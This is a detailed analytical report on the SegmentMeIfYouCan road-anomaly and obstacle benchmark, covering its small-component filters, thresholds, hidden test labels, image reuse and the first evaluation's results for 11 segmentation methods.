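Maximized entropy loses 24 percentage points because of 600 additional false alarms. Each has fewer than 50 pixels, so together they cover at most 29,400 pixels, or about 0.01% of the scored road in the 327 images. The pixel-level scores don't change, because they use the score map before anything is deleted.

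The filter also affects how methods compare. SynBoost scores twice as high as road inpainting without the filter, but the two are nearly tied with it because it removes seven eighths of road inpainting's false alarms.

In the anomaly track, removing the filter hardly changes most scores. Maximized entropy has a mean component F1 of 34.5% with the filter and 34.4% without it. The exception is the ensemble, which flags pixels where several networks with different starting weights disagree. Without the filter, its false alarms rise from 1,511 to 1,528,861, more than 15,000 per image, and its score falls from 3.4% to zero.

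This stability is suspicious because four of the ten methods have exactly the same number of false alarms with and without the filter, which would mean that none of them produced a false alarm below 500 pixels in 100 images. On the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found, removing the filter raises the false alarms of maximized entropy from 56 to 1,160. Most of the "unfiltered" masks in the anomaly track may have lost their small components at an earlier stage, but Chan and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

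Some other entries can't be right if both columns use the same masks. Removing the filter can only add predicted components and doesn't change the PPV of the existing ones, so the number of false alarms can't fall. But it falls slightly for three methods in the anomaly track, and from 350 to 123 in the obstacle track for the void classifier, which is trained with the Cityscapes void regions as examples of the unknown. The large losses in the obstacle track are too consistent to be an error of this kind, but the anomaly-track comparison is weak evidence that the filter makes no difference there.

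Chan and colleagues write that they based the limits of 500 and 50 pixels on the smallest true components, but their appendix gives the smallest sizes as 122 and 18 pixels. If a method outlines the 18-pixel obstacle perfectly, the default procedure therefore filters out the correct prediction and counts a miss.

A prediction large enough to pass the filter can't match a tiny object well. In the obstacle track, the minimum is 50 pixels, so the 18-pixel obstacle can reach an sIoU of at most 18 / 50, or 0.36, which is a hit at only three of the 11 thresholds. In the anomaly track, the minimum is 500 pixels, so the 122-pixel component can reach at most 122 / 500, or 0.244, which is below the lowest threshold. Under the default procedure, it can be a hit only if the same prediction also covers a neighbouring anomaly whose pixels don't count.

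In the anomaly track, the effect of the 500-pixel limit also depends on image resolution. The limit is 0.054% of a 1280 × 720 image but only 0.024% of a 2048 × 1024 image. The filter can therefore remove an object from the smaller image and keep one that fills the same share of the larger image.

The filter removes few correct detections from the obstacle track. Without it, road inpainting misses 127 obstacles instead of 131 at $\tau$ = 0.5, and no other method gains more than four hits. This is partly because the methods rarely find such small obstacles.

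The filter's drawback is greater on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the objects are small and the anomaly-track limit of 500 pixels presumably applies. SynBoost misses 107 of the 165 objects with the filter and 97 without it. The filter still raises its mean component F1 from 13.3% to 38.0%, because it also removes 661 false alarms. The ten extra misses might matter more to a driver than they do in this score, since the smallest components include distant objects that the car still has time to avoid.

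Like the default value of $\delta$, the two size limits come from the test labels. Chan and colleagues therefore disclose them so that participants who prepare their own masks can apply the same limits.

### How much the default threshold costs

The default threshold $\delta$ maximises pixel-level F1, but a different threshold may produce better components for a given method. Raising $\delta$ removes specks and separates merged regions, but it also shrinks correct detections and can erase faint ones.

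Chan and colleagues varied $\delta$ for six methods and recorded the mean component F1 at each value. The default $\delta$ is close to the best choice for most of them. It is the best choice for SynBoost and the void classifier in the obstacle track, and for one method in the anomaly track, Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how much a network's output varies when random parts of the network are switched off.

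The largest gap in the anomaly track is 2.8 percentage points, for maximized entropy. In the obstacle track it is 4.1 points, for maximum softmax, whose best threshold is 0.30 away from the default.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the default threshold is a legitimate choice, which is fair for the stronger methods. Maximized entropy could reach about 37.3% instead of 34.5%, a relative gain of less than a tenth. The loss is much more serious for maximum softmax, which scores 6.9% but could reach about 11.0%, so the default removes more than a third of its attainable score. Maximum softmax would still be among the weaker methods, but its distance from the others is partly due to the threshold rule.

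## Hidden test labels and the public leaderboard

Participants can't compute these scores for the test sets themselves because only the organisers have the labels. Chan and colleagues keep the labels private because public annotations allow overfitting, in which a method adapts to one test set's peculiarities instead of learning the general task. Hiding the labels prevents the most direct forms of overfitting but not all, partly because about a third of the images in each track came from older datasets.

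### From download to leaderboard

A leaderboard entry takes five steps:

1. The participant downloads the test images from Zenodo, a public research archive, or from a mirror.
2. The participant runs the method on the images that come with labels, 10 for the anomaly track and 30 for the obstacle track, to check that it works with the benchmark's software.
3. The participant runs the method on the test images. The software loads them one at a time and saves a score map for each.
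4. The participant sends the score maps to the organisers, and can add masks to replace the default ones.
5. The organisers compare the predictions with the hidden labels, and their software writes the results to a file that updates the public leaderboard.

In their slides, Chan and colleagues refer participants to the benchmark's website for submission instructions. Neither the slides nor the 2021 paper mentions a limit on repeated entries.

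The three research groups behind the benchmark agreed to share its upkeep so that at least one person is always reachable. The leaderboard of November 2023 includes methods that were not in the first comparison, so the organisers kept adding entries after the release. The evaluation code is on GitHub and the images have several mirrors, but if the organisers stopped responding, nobody could score a new method on the test sets. The later benchmark *OoDIS* instead takes entries through Codalab, a platform for hosting competitions. Its instructions, *Submit Your Method*, specify a zip file of predictions in a fixed folder structure.

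Outsiders also can't check the published test scores. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and, as a partial substitute, let anyone reproduce their results on the labelled images. The lack of outside checks matters because the organisers also compete. At least five of the 11 methods in the first comparison come from papers by members of the team, including maximized entropy, which has the best main scores in both tracks. There is no sign that they tuned these methods on the test labels, but hiding the labels from participants doesn't prevent organisers from doing so.

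### Three degrees of secrecy

Lost and Found and BDD-Anomaly are fully public, while SegmentMeIfYouCan hides only the test labels. Fishyscapes also kept its test images private, so participants had to submit a working program. According to Lis and colleagues, the Fishyscapes organisers ran these programs on the private test set and calculated the scores.

| | Lost and Found, BDD-Anomaly | SegmentMeIfYouCan | Fishyscapes |
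|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | public | public | private |
| Test labels | public | private | private |
| What participants submit | nothing | predictions | a program |
| Who calculates the scores | each research group | the organisers | the organisers |
| Can participants label the test images by hand? | no need | yes | no, unless they find the originals |
| Can organisers test old entries on new images? | no | no | yes |

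The exception in the Fishyscapes column matters for its real photographs, because they come from the public Lost and Found dataset.

Organisers who have a method's program can test it on images that didn't exist when its developers finished it. The plan to add new objects to Fishyscapes Web every three months depended on this. SegmentMeIfYouCan's organisers could apply a new measure to score maps they have kept, but to test methods on new photographs they would have to ask every participant to run their method again.

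The drawback is that organisers have to get other people's software running and provide the hardware for it. In Chan and colleagues' speed comparison, the slowest method took 64 seconds per image, so it would need about seven and a half hours for the 427 test images of both tracks. When participants submit predictions instead, they run the methods themselves, but the organisers can't verify how long a method took or whether it used the same settings throughout. WildDash requires identical settings for all images, a rule that is hard to enforce from predictions alone.

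Developers can also adapt to a benchmark that keeps images private. Lis and colleagues assumed that developers had tuned the older methods for Fishyscapes, including its Lost and Found part, which they could do using the public validation images.

### What hidden labels prevent

If test labels are public, a developer can train a network directly on the test set. A less obvious danger is choosing settings by their test scores. For example, a developer whose method smooths its score map could try 50 smoothing strengths in an afternoon and report the best result, which would partly reflect how well that strength suits these particular images. Hiding the labels means that every trial requires a submission.

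Participants can still label the public images by hand. The two test sets contain 650 components, so outlining them all at five minutes each would take about 54 hours. The published labelling rules would help, and most of the objects are easy for a person to recognise. A participant's labels would differ from the hidden ones mainly in the exact outlines and in the choices between "anomaly" and "void", such as for a chair outside a café.

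Chan and colleagues write that the data are for testing only and that nobody should train on them. But they receive only predictions, so they can't detect whether a participant has broken this rule.

Just looking at the images can also influence a method. Anyone who browses the anomaly track will notice that most of the photographs show animals and could choose similar training photographs. This is much harder to forbid than training on hand-made labels, because researchers normally look at the images their methods fail on.

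Repeated submissions also provide information about the test set. Suppose a group submits ten equally good versions of a method, and their scores on this test set vary randomly, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the ten will on average score 1.5 points above the method's true level. With 100 versions, the advantage grows to 2.5 points. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since picking the best version is ordinary practice.

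A participant could use submissions to find out individual labels. If a mask contains only one flagged region, the published mean PPV is that region's PPV, which is 100% if the whole region is labelled as an anomaly and zero if the whole region is labelled as normal. This risk is mostly theoretical, because organisers would probably notice such a mask and labelling by hand is easier. Choosing the best of many ordinary-looking entries is more likely and harder to detect.

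Other driving benchmarks have explicit rules against this. WildDash tells participants not to use submissions to adjust parameters or training data, and its organisers approve each result before the participant is notified. The KITTI road benchmark, which tests how well methods find the road and its lanes, is stricter. According to cvlibs' *Road/Lane Detection Evaluation 2013*, it doesn't accept minor modifications of existing algorithms, which developers must instead evaluate on part of the training set. New users must describe their work and name the journal or conference where they intend to publish it. The organisers also delete entries that are six months old and still anonymous or without a paper.

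### The labelled images as a guide

The 10 and 30 labelled images are the obvious place to compare versions of a method before submitting. Chan and colleagues call them unrepresentative, and their results support this. The table gives scores for four methods in the anomaly track. Image resynthesis recreates each photograph from the predicted class labels and looks for differences from the original.

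| Method | AuPRC, 10 labelled images | AuPRC, test set | Mean component F1, 10 labelled images | Mean component F1, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 80.7% | 85.5% | 41.6% | 34.5% |
| Image resynthesis | 76.4% | 52.3% | 15.0% | 12.9% |
| SynBoost | 68.8% | 56.4% | 15.7% | 11.5% |
| Maximum softmax | 40.4% | 28.0% | 16.7% | 5.9% |

On the labelled images, image resynthesis has a higher AuPRC than SynBoost but a lower component F1. Both comparisons reverse on the test set, so a developer who used the labelled images to choose between the two would pick the wrong one by either measure. Maximum softmax has the second-best component F1 of all ten methods on the labelled images but ranks only seventh on the test set.

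These images contain just 16 components, so a single object can change the ranking. At a matching threshold of 0.5, maximum softmax finds six of the components and has an F1 of 19.7%. If it found only five, its F1 would be 16.7%. This three-point drop is larger than the 1.7-point gap between maximum softmax and image resynthesis in the table.

The 30 labelled obstacle images are a better guide to how methods rank on the test set. Ranked by AuPRC, the 11 methods are in the same order on both sets, except for two swapped pairs of neighbours. But every method scores higher on the labelled images, by 0.6 to 37.8 percentage points. A developer could therefore use these images to tell a strong method from a weak one, but not to predict a method's test score or to fine-tune it.

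Maximized entropy ranks first on both measures in both labelled sets and both test sets, so even the small labelled sets are enough to identify a clear leader. Later developers mostly have to choose between similar versions of one method, which requires more labelled data. The older public datasets are a natural source, but one of them overlaps with the test set.

### Reused images

The 2019 Road Anomaly dataset supplied 32 of the 100 images in the anomaly track. EPFL offers the dataset's images and pixel labels as a free download and states on the same page that the dataset is now part of SegmentMeIfYouCan. Almost a third of the track's test images therefore have public labels. These labels are older than the hidden ones and lack the void class and later corrections, but they mark the anomalies.

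The obstacle track has a similar share of reused images, 105 out of 327. These images come from the Road Obstacles dataset, which Lis and colleagues said in 2020 they would publish. *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction With Segmentation Coupling* (2021), by a different research group, reports results on both Road Anomaly and Road Obstacles. That group must have had labels for both or had someone else calculate the scores, so the obstacle labels were probably available by 2021, too.

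The old labels are a problem mainly because they make it easy and normal to measure performance on images from the hidden test. What they reveal matters less, since people can see the objects without any labels. Road Anomaly has only 60 images, and more than half of them are in the test set. A developer who tries several versions of a method on Road Anomaly and submits the best one has therefore chosen it partly by its performance on test images.

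Many later researchers have tested their methods on Road Anomaly. *Anomaly Detection On Road Anomaly*, HyperAI's collection of published results, lists an average precision of 90.3% for RbA and 79.7% for Mask2Anomaly, the method of Rai and colleagues. RbA also has results in SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track. This confirms that developers use the older dataset, but not that they used it to choose their settings, because the Road Anomaly score in a paper may have been measured only after all settings were final.

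Suppose a method normally finds half of the anomaly pixels, and the 32 reused images contain 32% of them. In the worst case, where the method has memorised those images completely, its recall would rise from 50% to 66% without any improvement on new scenes. Choosing settings on Road Anomaly would have a much smaller effect, but it could still change the order of closely ranked methods.

The reuse matters for road inpainting, because its developers had already tested it on the 105 reused obstacle images. It had an average precision of 84.7% on those images with an estimated road area. On all 327 images it reaches only 52.6%. Familiarity with the old images might explain part of the difference, but the 222 new ones may also be harder.

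The organisers could separate these explanations by publishing each method's scores on the new and reused images separately. They know which images are which, and they already break down results by object type and road surface. The 2021 paper does not include this comparison.

The dataset names can also cause confusion. PyTorch-OOD, a software library for detecting unfamiliar inputs, offers both Road Anomaly and SegmentMeIfYouCan as test sets. Its SegmentMeIfYouCan loader (*Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.smiyc*) builds its list of images from the folder of label masks. Because the organisers don't publish the test labels, this folder can hold only the small labelled sets. A "RoadAnomaly21" score calculated with the library therefore comes from those labelled images and isn't comparable with the leaderboard scores of the same name.

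### Open rules on training data

Participants may choose their network and training data. Chan and colleagues allow outlier data for training a method to recognize unfamiliar objects and to handle scenes that differ from Cityscapes. Their results tables mark which methods need such data.

Maximized entropy shows how outlier data enter the training. Its developers used photographs from COCO, a large general image collection, and left out those with objects from the Cityscapes classes. They then retrained the network to reduce a combined error:

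$$L = (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{known}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{outlier}}, \qquad L_{\text{outlier}} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \ln \sigma_c$$

$L_{\text{known}}$ is the usual classification error, averaged over the Cityscapes pixels. $L_{\text{outlier}}$ is the error for a single outlier pixel, and training averages this error over the outlier pixels. $C$ is the number of classes, and $\sigma_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$. $\lambda$, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much the outlier photographs count.

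The outlier error is lowest when all shares are equal. The toy network with three classes labels a tiger "person", with shares of 0.017, 0.047 and 0.936. If the tiger appears in an outlier photograph, the error is 2.40, whereas equal shares would give 1.10. Training therefore makes the network less certain about tigers and, if the effect generalises, about other unfamiliar objects. The method's success depends on both this formula and the photographs its developers chose.

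The same mark for outlier data covers very different sources. The void classifier and maximized entropy both have it, but the void classifier's extra examples come from the void regions of Cityscapes. These include caravans and trailers, which may have helped it with unfamiliar vehicles. On test images with only vehicles, its FPR95 is 39.2%, compared with 72.2% for Monte Carlo dropout, which uses the same type of network without outlier data. On images with only animals, the figures are much closer, at 66.9% and 74.0%. This evidence is not conclusive, because the void classifier's AuPRC is about seven points higher than Monte Carlo dropout's in both groups.

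The leaderboard ranks whole systems, each made up of a network, its training data, a way of scoring pixels and sometimes a way of making masks. If one entry beats another, its method for detecting anomalies may be better, or its developers may have used a stronger network or more suitable training images. To test the detection method alone, researchers would have to keep the other parts the same.

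Open rules still make sense for a benchmark with a practical aim. A car manufacturer wants the best complete system and has no reason to limit itself to Cityscapes. Strict rules would also be hard to enforce, because predictions don't show what data a network learned from.

The growing use of large general-purpose networks makes this harder to control. Every photograph in the anomaly track was already on the web under an open licence, so a network trained on huge collections of web images may have processed some of them, and neither the participant nor the organisers could easily find out. The network still wouldn't have the hidden masks, but the scenes might no longer be new to it.

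### The organisers' own warnings

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that private labels don't remove the risk of overfitting, because the research community could still design methods that suit this benchmark too closely, as with any other. This can happen even if every group follows the rules, since over the years researchers build on the methods that did well on the leaderboard and abandon those that did badly.

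They also worry that readers could mistake a high score for a safety guarantee. They write that the benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment" and that its datasets are far too small to represent every possible anomaly. They think certification would require at least a larger dataset.

Even a perfect result on the obstacle track would not guarantee that a method never misses an obstacle. If the track's 388 obstacles were a random sample of what cars encounter, a method with a true miss rate of $p$ would find all of them with probability $(1-p)^{388}$. This is 5% when $p$ is about 0.8%, so a method with a perfect score could still miss one obstacle in 130. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the researchers chose and placed the objects themselves and photographed many of them on the same few roads.

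## What the first evaluation showed about the design

No method came near a perfect score in 2021. For the first leaderboard, Chan and colleagues ran 11 existing methods on the obstacle track and all but one of them on the anomaly track, because that one works only on roads. Those scores are now out of date. In *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection* (2024), for example, Shoeb and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on the obstacle track. But the 2021 evaluation also covers older datasets, so readers can still use it to judge whether the new photographs, the second track and the component-level scores made a difference.

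### The 11 methods

Three methods come from image classification. Maximum softmax flags pixels where the network's largest softmax share is low. ODIN does the same after changing each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's confidence and dividing the class numbers by a constant before softmax. Mahalanobis distance compares the network's internal features $h$ at a pixel with the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the features of each known class:

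$$s = \min_c \,(h-\mu_c)^T\, \Sigma_c^{-1}\, (h-\mu_c)$$

If $h$ were a single number, this score would be the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in standard deviations, so a pixel three standard deviations away would score 9.

Monte Carlo dropout and the ensemble measure how much several outputs for the same pixel disagree. Embedding density, the feature-based method from Fishyscapes, learns which internal features are common in Cityscapes. The void classifier and maximized entropy train on examples of the unknown. Image resynthesis, SynBoost and road inpainting reconstruct the image and compare it with the original.

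All figures in the table are percentages, and a lower FPR95 is better.

| Method | Anomaly AuPRC | Anomaly FPR95 | Anomaly component F1 | Obstacle AuPRC | Obstacle FPR95 | Obstacle component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 72.0 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| ODIN | 33.1 | 71.7 | 6.0 | 21.2 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 87.0 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
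| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 | 69.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 50.6 | 1.0 |
| Ensemble | 17.7 | 91.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 |
| Void classifier | 36.8 | 63.5 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Embedding density | 37.5 | 70.8 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 46.4 | 2.4 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| Road inpainting | – | – | – | 52.6 | 47.1 | 40.2 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 61.9 | 11.5 | 70.3 | 3.1 | 40.4 |
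| Maximized entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 34.5 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 54.2 |

Maximized entropy has the best score in every column. It was also the fastest of the nine methods that Chan and colleagues timed. It took 1.07 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel about 15 metres.

### Separation on old and new images

Chan and colleagues argue that their datasets add new challenges because the performance gap between methods borrowed from image classification and methods built for segmentation is wider on them than on older datasets. They compare RoadAnomaly21 with the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost and Found for the anomaly track, and RoadObstacle21 with the Lost and Found test set for the obstacle track.

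The first evaluation used the benchmark's filtered version of Lost and Found, which leaves out every image with a known class labelled as an obstacle or with invalid annotations. This left 1,043 of 1,203 images, 12 of 13 scenes and seven of nine object types. The 160 deleted images contained only 155 components, so at least five of those images had none, which fits the missing annotations that Lis and colleagues had noticed. The remaining images kept their original labels. There are no published scores for the unfiltered set, so it isn't clear how much the filter changed the ranking.

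The table compares ODIN with maximized entropy on all four test sets, with ODIN's figure first in each cell.

| Test set | AuPRC | FPR95 | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, filtered | 51.0% / 77.9% | 30.7% / 9.7% | 38.1% / 55.0% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 21.2% / 85.1% | 15.4% / 0.8% | 10.0% / 54.2% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 15.5% / 44.3% | 38.4% / 37.7% | 9.7% / 30.0% |
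| RoadAnomaly21 | 33.1% / 85.5% | 71.7% / 15.0% | 6.0% / 34.5% |

On obstacles, the AuPRC gap between maximized entropy and ODIN grows from 26.9 percentage points on Lost and Found to 63.9 on RoadObstacle21. ODIN falls from 51% to 21.2%, and part of that drop may reflect the larger scored area. RoadObstacle21 has about 2.6 times as much scored road per obstacle pixel as Lost and Found, so a method that makes errors at the same rate produces 2.6 times as many false alarms per hit. That would lower a precision of 51% to 29%. This is only a rough guide, since AuPRC averages many precision values, but it suggests that rarer obstacles could account for much of ODIN's drop. They can't account for maximized entropy's improvement from 77.9% to 85.1%, because the same calculation would lower its score to 58%.

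Both methods have a lower FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 than on Lost and Found. This measure doesn't depend on how rare the obstacles are, so RoadObstacle21 is not simply a harder version of Lost and Found. The gap between the methods shrinks from 21.0 to 14.6 points, but ODIN's false-alarm rate goes from three times that of maximized entropy to 19 times.

RoadObstacle21's advantage over the filtered Lost and Found images is clearest among the strong methods. On the filtered Lost and Found images, road inpainting has an AuPRC of 83.0%, SynBoost 81.8% and maximized entropy 77.9%, so a developer has little reason to prefer one over another. On RoadObstacle21, the scores of the same three methods are far apart and in the opposite order.

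The anomaly track also separates ODIN from maximized entropy more clearly than Fishyscapes does, especially by FPR95, which is almost equal for the two methods on Fishyscapes. The results for Mahalanobis distance differ even more between the two datasets. Its FPR95 is 8.7% on Fishyscapes, the best of all methods, but 87.0% on RoadAnomaly21, the second worst. Chan and colleagues attribute its good result on Fishyscapes to the similarity between those images and Cityscapes, which is plausible because the method measures distance from Cityscapes features.

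In 2021, component F1 scores on the new anomaly images showed one method to be good but barely separated the others. Maximized entropy scored 34.5%, while the other nine methods scored between 2.9% and 12.9%. The nine lowest scores on Fishyscapes were more spread out, ranging from 0.4% to 30.0%.

A wide gap between methods doesn't prove that a test is good. The new images could have been a fair sample of what cars encounter even if purpose-built methods had done badly on them. The reason the classification methods fell behind matters more, and the scores for each road surface partly explain it.

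### What the road surfaces explain

The table shows AuPRC for four methods on each of the seven surfaces in RoadObstacle21. The last row, calculated for this report, is the average of the seven scores, weighted by the number of images for each surface.

| Surface | Maximized entropy | Road inpainting | Mahalanobis distance | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 98.6% | 88.4% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| Dark asphalt after rain | 96.9% | 77.0% | 46.7% | 74.8% |
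| Grey asphalt | 94.8% | 93.5% | 84.7% | 73.8% |
| Brick | 93.9% | 93.5% | 83.6% | 48.8% |
| Cracked road with snow around it | 77.1% | 21.0% | 25.9% | 14.9% |
| Motorway | 64.3% | 83.1% | 61.2% | 9.9% |
| Wet road reflecting the sun | 43.2% | 29.4% | 13.9% | 2.8% |
| All 327 images pooled | 85.1% | 52.6% | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| Average over surfaces | 79.1% | 66.7% | 52.3% | 41.4% |

Mahalanobis distance scores above 80% on grey asphalt and brick but only 20.9% overall, which is lower than its score on six of the seven surfaces. The likely reason is that the overall score applies one threshold to every image, while the method needs different thresholds to find many obstacles on different surfaces. For example, if glare shifts the features of a whole wet road away from anything in Cityscapes, ordinary pixels on that road get higher anomaly scores than real obstacles on brick.

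Chan and colleagues write that methods from image classification "do not generalize well" to these tasks. For Mahalanobis distance, the results for each road surface suggest a narrower problem, which a developer might reduce by adjusting the method's scores to each road. Averaging over surfaces also narrows ODIN's gap to maximized entropy from 64 points to 38. Much of the gap on the new data therefore comes from mixing very different roads in one test. This supports the design, since a car also drives on different roads in one trip, and Lost and Found tests this less.

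No method is best on every road surface. Road inpainting beats maximized entropy by almost 19 points of AuPRC on the motorway, and it also has the higher component F1 on grey asphalt and brick. Wet roads in low sun are hard for every method, with maximized entropy at an AuPRC of 43.2% and SynBoost at 43.1%. AuPRC also depends on the share of pixels that obstacles cover, which Chan and colleagues don't give for each surface, so these figures reflect more than the difficulty of the surface.

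Road inpainting replaces maximized entropy as the best method on the additional night and snowstorm images. Its AuPRC is 51.2% at night and 55.3% in snowstorms, against 41.0% and 30.5% for maximized entropy. Road inpainting's developers had already tested it on their own snowfall pictures, which may have given it an advantage in snowstorms. Still, maximized entropy's clear lead in the main ranking depends on excluding the night and snowstorm images.

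### Whether two tracks were needed

Some methods rank differently in the two tracks, which is a reason to have both. Among the ten methods that ran on both, maximized entropy, SynBoost and image resynthesis have the three highest AuPRC scores in each track, but the order changes further down. Embedding density beats maximum softmax on anomalies, 37.5% to 28.0%, but loses to it on obstacles, 0.8% to 15.7%. The void classifier and Monte Carlo dropout also beat maximum softmax on anomalies and lose to it on obstacles.

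Chan and colleagues note this reversal, but differences between the underlying segmentation networks complicate the comparison. All three methods build on the same network, whose mean overlap with the true class regions is 80.3% on the Cityscapes validation images. Maximum softmax uses a stronger network, with 90.3%. The weaker network may perform worse on unfamiliar roads, whichever method uses it.

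Comparing methods that share a network avoids this problem, and it shows that different methods do better on the two test sets. Of the three methods on the weaker network, embedding density has the highest AuPRC in the anomaly track and the lowest in the obstacle track. On the stronger network, Mahalanobis distance scores lower than maximum softmax on anomalies (20.0% against 28.0%) but higher on obstacles (20.9% against 15.7%).

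Embedding density's failure on RoadObstacle21 is specific to that dataset's photographs, so it doesn't establish that the anomaly and obstacle tasks favour different methods. Lost and Found also tests obstacles on the road, and there embedding density scores 61.7% against 30.1% for maximum softmax. It also beats maximum softmax on Fishyscapes. Chan and colleagues attribute the failure to the variety of road surfaces, but embedding density reaches only 1.8% even on grey asphalt. The camera may also matter, because Lost and Found has the same recording set-up as Cityscapes, while the researchers took the RoadObstacle21 pictures themselves.

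The 2021 evaluation doesn't score the same photographs both over the whole scene and on the road alone, so it can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the images. Its results justify a second set of photographs, but the argument for a second task still depends on clearer labels and practical use.

### What component scores changed

Maximized entropy wins both tracks at pixel and component level, so the component scores don't change the winner. They do reverse some pairs further down:

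| Test set | Higher AuPRC | Higher mean component F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | SynBoost, 56.4% against 52.3% | Image resynthesis, 12.9% against 11.5% |
| RoadObstacle21 | Image resynthesis, 37.2% against 21.2% | ODIN, 10.0% against 9.5% |
| RoadObstacle21 | Mahalanobis distance, 20.9% against 15.7% | Maximum softmax, 6.9% against 5.5% |
| Lost and Found, filtered | Embedding density, 61.7% against 51.0% | ODIN, 38.1% against 30.8% |
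| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | Monte Carlo dropout, 14.4% against 11.7% | Void classifier, 14.9% against 4.3% |

The F1 differences on the two new sets are at most 1.4 points, too small to mean much. The reversals on the older sets are larger. The one on Lost and Found may have occurred because embedding density computes its scores on a coarser grid and then enlarges them to the full image, which tends to blur outlines. At the most lenient matching threshold, 0.25, it finds 1,063 of the 1,709 obstacles, compared with 996 for ODIN. At 0.75, it finds 183, compared with 360 for ODIN. AuPRC does not show this difference because most of the pixels in a blurred detection can still be correct.

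In the obstacle track, the counts behind the F1 score are more informative than the score. Road inpainting misses fewer obstacles than maximized entropy at all three published matching thresholds. At a threshold of 0.25, it misses 79 of 388 obstacles, while maximized entropy misses 136. Maximized entropy has the higher F1 because it raises far fewer false alarms, 151 compared with 580. A developer who cares most about missed obstacles could reasonably prefer road inpainting, even though its AuPRC is more than 30 points lower.

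The component scores also depend heavily on how the organisers process the masks. In the April 2021 preprint, road inpainting had a mean component F1 of 10.1%, level with ODIN at 9.2%. In the final paper it has 40.2%, level with SynBoost, although its AuPRC fell slightly, from 55.8% to 52.6%. The preprint used a different criterion for false alarms. It also describes the filter for small components, but it reports 5,488 false alarms for road inpainting at a matching threshold of 0.5. That is much closer to the final paper's unfiltered count of 4,789 than to its filtered count of 586, so the filter may not have worked for this method at first.

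Chan and colleagues note that component F1 is much lower than the best pixel-level F1 and take this as evidence that component-level evaluation is important. For maximized entropy in the anomaly track, the two figures are 34.5% and 77.4%. But the component score averages over matching thresholds as strict as 0.75, so it is lower partly because the standard is stricter. The error counts are better evidence, because at a matching threshold of 0.5 the best method raises more than four false alarms per anomaly image, which can't be inferred from its AuPRC of 85.5%.

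### Object types and sizes

The table breaks down the anomaly-track results by object type for the three methods with the highest overall AuPRC.

| Method | AuPRC: animals | AuPRC: vehicles | AuPRC: other | Component F1: animals | Component F1: vehicles | Component F1: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 92.2% | 79.0% | 51.6% | 41.9% | 16.2% | 25.4% |
| SynBoost | 54.7% | 57.8% | 43.1% | 10.3% | 7.4% | 21.4% |
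| Image resynthesis | 51.4% | 57.8% | 40.4% | 16.4% | 6.1% | 12.9% |

Chan and colleagues write that methods designed for anomaly segmentation do worse on vehicles than on other types of anomaly. This is true by component F1, but by AuPRC all three methods do worst on the "other objects" type, and two do best on vehicles. This may be because a network recognises parts of an unusual vehicle, such as the wheels of a carriage, and the method flags only the rest. The method would then get many pixels right but outline the object poorly.

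Maximized entropy scores 40 points lower on other objects than on animals, which may be due to its outlier data. That data comes from COCO, which contains many photographs of animals such as cows, sheep and horses. The developers had no need to remove them because Cityscapes has no animal class, so the method may partly be recognising animals it was trained on. However, the dataset has only 11 images of other objects, so a few difficult scenes could also cause much of the drop.

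The component figures in this breakdown don't match the main results. Maximized entropy has an overall F1 of 28.7% here but 34.5% in the main results. The preprint reports 29.0%, so the breakdown probably uses the preprint's criterion for false alarms. Its component figures can show which type is hardest for a method but are not comparable with the leaderboard.

Chan and colleagues also found that methods cover large components better than small ones in both tracks. Methods miss many of the smallest components entirely, so loose outlines can't be the only reason for the low scores on small components.

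Results on the Small Obstacle dataset, where the average component covers 0.03% of the image, are worse still. SynBoost has the highest AuPRC, at 12.5%, and maximized entropy has 4.9%. Even at the most lenient matching threshold, SynBoost misses 1,009 of 1,203 obstacles according to the results table, or 1,100 according to the text. Many of the images are also dark or blurred, which contributes to the poor results but suits the dataset's purpose of showing the value of LiDAR.

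### How much weight the ranking can bear

The unequal networks also affect comparisons between methods within a track. Image resynthesis comes third in the anomaly track with the weakest network, at 79.9% on Cityscapes, and might do better with the one that SynBoost uses. Maximized entropy and maximum softmax are easier to compare because their networks perform similarly, at 89.3% and 90.3%. The difference between them in the obstacle track, 85.1% against 15.7%, is therefore good evidence that retraining with outlier data helps. But maximized entropy also uses softmax entropy as its score, and the evaluation doesn't include that score without the retraining, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the outlier data. Outlier data also don't guarantee success, since the void classifier uses them and reaches only 9.2%.

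The benchmark team's own maximized entropy, image resynthesis and road inpainting methods did well, but its embedding density method has the lowest AuPRC in the obstacle track, so the results don't consistently favour the team's work. The team does have a less visible advantage, because people know best how to set up their own methods. ODIN, for example, depends on the size of its pixel changes and on the constant that divides the class scores, and a specialist might choose better values for both.

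Chan and colleagues report each score without error bars. At a matching threshold of 0.5, maximized entropy finds 54% of the 388 obstacles and 56% of the 262 anomalies. If every object were an independent sample, the 95% margins of error would be about 5 and 6 percentage points. The real margins are probably wider in the obstacle track, because many images show the same road. Differences between training runs would also widen the margins. Maximized entropy's lead over the other methods in the anomaly track is far too large to be due to chance, but the 0.2-point difference in component F1 between SynBoost and road inpainting is too small to show which is better.

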